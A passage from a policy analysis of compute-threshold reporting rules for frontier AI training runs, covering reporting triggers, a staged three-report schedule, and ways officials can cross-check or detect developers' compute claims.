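All these counting rules depend on a capable model eventually reaching the threshold. Most Claude models released in 2026 did not reach 10^26 FLOP, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of their compute were typically too high. In many cases the models used considerably less, according to a passage backslashN quotes. The models that fell short reportedly did so even with post-training counted.

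A training run that takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP would never have to be reported under a rule with a threshold of 10^26, whichever trigger and deadline the rule used. The developer has no plan to exceed the threshold and no reason to expect to, the running total never crosses it, and the final count is below it. If the threshold were 10^25, the same run on the example cluster would cross it after about six days, and any of the triggers would produce a report.

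California may already have had this problem. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's incident. According to IT之家, Anthropic's McCandlish said the Hugging Face break-in fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 threshold. He works for a competitor of OpenAI, and the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident may also have contributed.

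McCandlish's support for a threshold of 10^25 is more persuasive because he expects it to affect Anthropic more than most developers. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so more of its models probably fall between the two thresholds.

A lower threshold covers more models, though. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that forecasts based on outsiders' estimates may be too high, but the number will probably keep growing. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would again exclude the efficiently trained models that Kaplan and McCandlish described.

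### Other ways to trigger a report

A drafter could base the report on a training programme, meaning all the work a developer expects to do on related models within a set period, such as 12 months. Models would be related if they shared weights or private synthetic data. The developer would report once it expected the combined compute to exceed the threshold. This approach would cover the monthly updates in January and treat a late burst of post-training as part of the original plan.

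The notice would be less precise, because officials would not learn from it which update will matter or when to test it. A forecast for a whole year is also less reliable than one for a run that starts next week. The rule would need a careful definition of "related", or a company with many small, separate models could end up reporting them as one large programme. A programme that stays below the threshold would still go unreported.

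Developers could instead file at fixed intervals, as in the quarterly American proposal, but whether or not any run exceeds the threshold. Every large developer would list its models, the compute added to each since the last filing, and the new totals. Nobody would have to decide when continuous training starts or ends, and officials would learn about models below 10^26. The closest thing in the guidelines is the expectation that developers keep assessing systemic risk throughout a model's life, possibly with more thorough checks at regular intervals, but these are assessments, not filings.

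Fixed reporting intervals can delay disclosure. The example cluster performs 10^25 FLOP in six days, so a developer could start and finish a significant round of training just after one filing and not report it for almost three months. The rule would also need another way to decide who must file, such as revenue or the number of chips a company controls.

Regular filings could describe the company as well as its models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check the figures. Officials could use these measures to see when development is accelerating, even if no single run is large, but not to decide which model to test.

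The third option is a capability trigger, which requires a report when a model reaches a specified test result. It could cover an efficient model, a late improvement or a modified version of another company's model without anyone counting operations. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use other metrics alongside compute thresholds. The EU already has some of the powers it would need, because the Commission can add benchmarks to the criteria for systemic risk and designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP based on its capabilities.

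The main drawback of basing reporting on capability tests is the loss of early warning. Before training, a developer can only forecast a model's scores, and that forecast is less certain than a count of the chips it has booked. Officials also have to agree on the tests and replace them as models improve. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* considers capability tests the best measure in principle but found existing benchmarks too unsettled to rely on fully.

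That comment therefore proposed capability tests as an optional alternative to compute. This would mostly help developers that want to avoid a duty, because they could choose whichever measure gave them the better result. Under the proposal, a modified model would also count as no more capable than the original if it scored no higher in a majority of relevant categories. The comment lists six, including software engineering and the ability to act autonomously. A model could improve greatly in those two, stay the same in the other four and still count as no more capable.

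Relying on any single measure can also change how developers train. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to oaoage, Kaplan replied that a developer can shift its loss figure by changing how it trains or evaluates the model. He also warned that a limit on loss would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A reporting trigger based on loss would create a weaker version of the same incentive.

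A capability trigger therefore needs several tests, and the developer has to repeat them as the model changes. A model updated monthly would need 12 rounds of testing a year. Testing only after a large increase in compute would take less work, but it could miss an update that greatly improves the model with very little training.

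## Combining reports and checking them against each other

A single report can't give officials both early warning and test results. Erben and colleagues recommend one report before training, a second when training is complete and a third when the model is final, which would provide both. Officials can also compare the reports, which makes it harder for a developer to misreport a run.

### What each report should contain

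The first notice should cover only what the developer can know before the run. If officials asked for test results at that stage, the developer could only guess. The table shows which information belongs in each of the three reports.

| Subject | First notice, before training | Second report, after training | Third report, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Planned start and end | Actual start and end | Planned release |
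| Compute | Estimate, with a range | Final count, with a margin of error | Any compute added since the second report |
| Hardware | Number, type and location of chips | Chip-hours at each site, number format and measured utilisation | Changes only |
| Model design | Leave out | Active parameters and training tokens | Changes only |
| Test results | Not yet known | Results from checkpoints and early tests | Full results for the release version |
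| Safeguards | Not yet known | Controls on use by staff | Safeguards for customers |
| Copies of the weights | Who will be able to copy checkpoints | Where the copies are and who can make more | Where copies will be after release |
| Fingerprint of the parameter file | Does not exist yet | Include | Include, even if unchanged |

Erben and colleagues would also ask for basic facts about the architecture in the first notice, but those can wait. For the second report, they suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster, because logs for each chip would be unwieldy.

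Developers in the EU already have to record much of what belongs in the second report. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has fields for parameter count, training data size, compute, energy use, and training time in calendar days and chip-days. But it has no separate fields for utilisation or active parameters, which officials need in order to check the compute figure. The AI Office also sees the form only on request.

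The third report also has a close equivalent. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies that sign the code must send the AI Office a report on each model's characteristics, risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market. The notice under Article 52 serves as the first report, so the EU mainly lacks a filing when training ends.

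### A schedule for the example run

A drafter could set these deadlines:

- The first notice is due two weeks after the final decision on compute, and at least 14 days before training starts.
- The second report is due within seven days of the end of post-training, and before staff outside the development team use the model.
- The third report is due at least 30 days before anyone outside the company gets access, except to test the model.
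- A crossing notice is due within three days, but only if the developer filed no first notice or the run has exceeded its plan.

A run exceeds its plan when it uses over 30% more compute than the latest estimate. The table applies the deadlines to the example run, using an invented date for the final version of the model.

| Date | Day | Event | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | −42 | Executives approve the final training plan | Two-week deadline starts |
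| 4 May | −28 | | First notice due |
| 18 May | −14 | Scaling experiments end | Amendment, if the estimate has moved by more than 30% |
| 1 June | 0 | Training starts | |
| 6 June | 5 | Run passes 10^25 FLOP | None, because officials already know |
| 30 August | 90 | Post-training ends | Seven-day deadline starts |
| 6 September | 97 | | Second report due |
| 10 September | 101 | Staff start using the model | |
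| 25 September | 116 | Developer settles on the release version | |
| 2 October | 123 | | Third report due |
| 1 November | 153 | Selected partners get access | |
| 1 December | 183 | Public release | Update, if the model has changed |

If the developer had filed nothing before training, its crossing notice would be due on 9 June, with 81 days of the run left.

Now suppose the developer did file, but later extends the run from 90 days to 130 without amending the notice. On day 117 the total passes 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, 30% above the estimate, and a crossing notice is due on day 120. Only ten days of training remain by then, so the duty to amend matters more than the crossing notice. The crossing notice is a backstop, and officials can establish from the logs when it was due.

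Early notice also brings forward a deadline in the European Commission's Code of Practice. A company that signs the code must complete a safety and security framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Among other things, the framework sets the points during development at which the company will run quick tests, such as after a certain amount of training compute. If the developer of the example run notifies on 4 May, its framework is due on 1 June, the day training starts. If it waits until 20 June, two weeks after crossing 10^25, the framework is not due until 18 July, when the run is half over. The earlier deadline mainly affects companies notifying for the first time, because others should already have a framework.

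### Planned compute against final compute

The simplest check is to compare the first notice with the second report. Suppose the developer planned to use 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and reports a final count of 1.1 × 10^26. The difference may have an innocent explanation. For example, if utilisation was 29% instead of the expected 40%, the chips ran for the full 90 days but performed less computation than planned.

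But if the second report also gives 40% utilisation for 90 days, about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP are unaccounted for. That is 26 days of work for the whole cluster, and officials should ask what the chips were used for in that time. The developer may have trained a second model.

A wrong forecast should not itself be an offence. The Code of Practice treats the plans companies report to the AI Office as subject to change, and developers will give more useful estimates if they don't fear a penalty for getting them wrong.

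### The hardware estimate against the parameter estimate

Erben and colleagues would require developers to calculate compute in both standard ways. For the example run, with one trillion active parameters and 26 trillion tokens, the two estimates are almost the same.

The two estimates will often agree less closely than this. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, they differed by a factor of 1.4, plus or minus 0.68. Earlier work cited in the study put the largest difference to expect from honest reporting at a factor of about two. Chips repeating work after a failure can account for part of the gap.

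The study treats a gap of more than tenfold as implausible and therefore as evidence of non-compliance. It sets no rule for gaps between twofold and tenfold. A regulator could accept gaps of up to twofold, ask for the full calculation above that, and open an investigation above tenfold. Even then, officials should first rule out a simple mistake. For example, if a mixture-of-experts model uses a twelfth of its parameters for each token and someone enters all of them in the formula, the result will be 12 times too high.

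The study's annex would settle the official figure by taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, A and B:

harmonic mean = 2 × A × B ÷ (A + B)

The harmonic mean is always closer to the lower estimate than to the higher one, which is a drawback near a threshold. If the hardware estimate is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the parameter estimate is 7.5 × 10^24, the harmonic mean is 9.8 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. The ordinary average would be 1.1 × 10^25. A developer could avoid the duty to report by making its second estimate as low as it could defend. Using the higher estimate would be safer, unless the developer can explain why it is wrong.

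Because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, this check can also miss some false reports. The developer of the example run could falsely report a hardware estimate of 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold, and still be within a factor of two of its true parameter estimate. To get below 10^25, it would have to understate the total more than 15-fold, and the gap between the two estimates would reveal the false report. The comparison is therefore better at exposing runs far above the threshold than runs just above it.

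### The developer's figure against the cloud provider's

A cloud provider's bill for the example run would show 108 million chip-hours. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Dividing the developer's total by this maximum gives the utilisation that the total implies:

(1.5 × 10^26) ÷ (3.8 × 10^26) ≈ 40%

That utilisation is within the usual range of 20% to 60%. The false figure of 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP would imply 23%, which is low but believable, so the provider could not detect it from the bill alone and would also need readings of how busy the chips were. A claim of less than 10^25 FLOP would imply utilisation below 3%, and no company would pay for 50,000 chips for three months to use so little of their capacity.

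Officials need to know the number format for this calculation, because using the H100's 8-bit speed would give a utilisation of only 20% for the same run.

Getting the provider's data may be harder than using it. Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate or would have to enforce its law abroad. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud providers for the data and submit it as proof of compliance. An honest developer has good reason to take part, and officials could look more closely at one that refuses.

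The provider's figure is a weaker check when the developer and the provider belong to the same company. Officials could then turn to electricity use. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the example run uses about 151,000 megawatt-hours. An official can divide that total by the draw per chip to get 108 million chip-hours, then compare the result with the company's claim. The company would find it hard to falsify its electricity use because the electricity supplier has its own meter readings. But under the European Commission's documentation form, a developer may enter "N/A" for energy if its hardware provider has not supplied the necessary information. A reporting rule should require the provider to supply that information.

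Figures that match perfectly can still be false, because a careful developer could alter them all consistently. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing reported figures cannot reliably detect fraud, and that direct verification would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

Spot checks cost less than checking every day's records, but Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that neither the American order nor the AI Act had a robust system for them. An inspector could pick ten of the example run's 90 days at random and compare the developer's logs for those days with the provider's records. If the developer had falsified ten days, the inspector would have about a 71% chance of picking at least one of them. The developer should not know in advance which days the inspector will choose.

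### Runs that nobody declares

None of these checks works if the developer files nothing. Moving the deadline makes no difference to a company that intends to ignore it, so officials need ways to find training runs without relying on the developer's report.

Regulators can start with the hardware. Erben and colleagues suggest keeping a map of large clusters and their owners. Some of this information is public because companies often announce their purchases, as Meta did when it said it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. A registry like the one Chaudhry proposed would supply more. If a company with 50,000 linked chips had declared no runs for a year, an official could ask how it had used them.

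Secret clusters are harder to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. It also notes that no published study has measured how often detection based on power use raises false alarms. Erben and colleagues would reserve intrusive monitoring for companies that officials suspect of persistent fraud, which seems right.

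Officials can also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. Erben and colleagues recommend investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Kaplan's recent disclosure weakened the case for this method by showing that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind Claude models. An official who relied on such estimates might have accused Anthropic of hiding runs when it was training efficiently. An unusually high score is therefore a good reason to question a company, but weak evidence that it broke the reporting rules. Officials also cannot test a model that a company keeps secret.

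Employees are more likely to know about a secret run. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues want reporting channels that are also open to cloud providers' staff and accept anonymous reports. The directive may offer little protection to an engineer outside the EU, so a similar law where the developer is based would help.

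Penalties then have to make concealment cost a company more than it gains. The EU's fines are large enough to matter, unlike those in the 2024 American proposal for developers. But a company that expects a one in ten chance of being caught may treat a €300 million fine as a €30 million risk, so better detection strengthens every penalty. A rule should also punish concealment much more heavily than lateness and reduce the fine for a company that comes forward, so that a missed deadline doesn't become a reason to stay silent.

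The most thorough remedy would be a reliable meter in each chip that counts operations whether or not the developer has filed a report. An H100 already has counters that track operations, but its makers designed them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software might be able to alter them. A more secure design puts a second processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor all the data going in and out.

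In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated this kind of metering as still needing research and development. It cited an estimate of 18 months to four years for the chipmakers' work and four more years for the new chips to become common. If the work had begun that month, the meters would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034, though older chips would still lack them. A rule written now has to rely on billing records, which officials could use immediately.

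### Whether three reports mean three times the work

A staged system triples the number of filings and gives the government three sets of secrets to protect instead of one, and companies could fairly object to both. But the reports need not repeat each other, which weakens the objection. The first could fit on about a page, even with the dates, the hardware and a contact person added to the two items in the European Commission's guidelines. The second draws on records that a developer in the EU must keep anyway, and the third overlaps with what the developer already has to prepare for release.

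Three reports would take about 250 hours, even at the 83 hours per filing that the American estimate implies. That is less time than a year of the quarterly filings the same agency proposed would take, although a developer with several large runs would spend more. For a model with monthly updates, the rule should require new second and third reports only after a substantial increase in compute or capability. The Code of Practice also allows simpler reporting by smaller companies.

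The concern about secrets is harder to answer. The European Commission promises to keep the data confidential, but hackers could still steal it. The second report poses a greater risk than the first notice because it lists the model's size, its training data and the places where the company stores the weights, which would be especially valuable to a thief.

A regulator can reduce the danger by holding less information. The developer could keep the most sensitive details on its own premises and send the regulator only a digital fingerprint of the file containing them. If the compute figures later disagreed, officials could inspect the file there and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed it since the filing date. For the example run, the AI Office could hold the compute total, the chip-hours and the dates, while the developer kept the parameter count, the token count and the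 list of storage sites.
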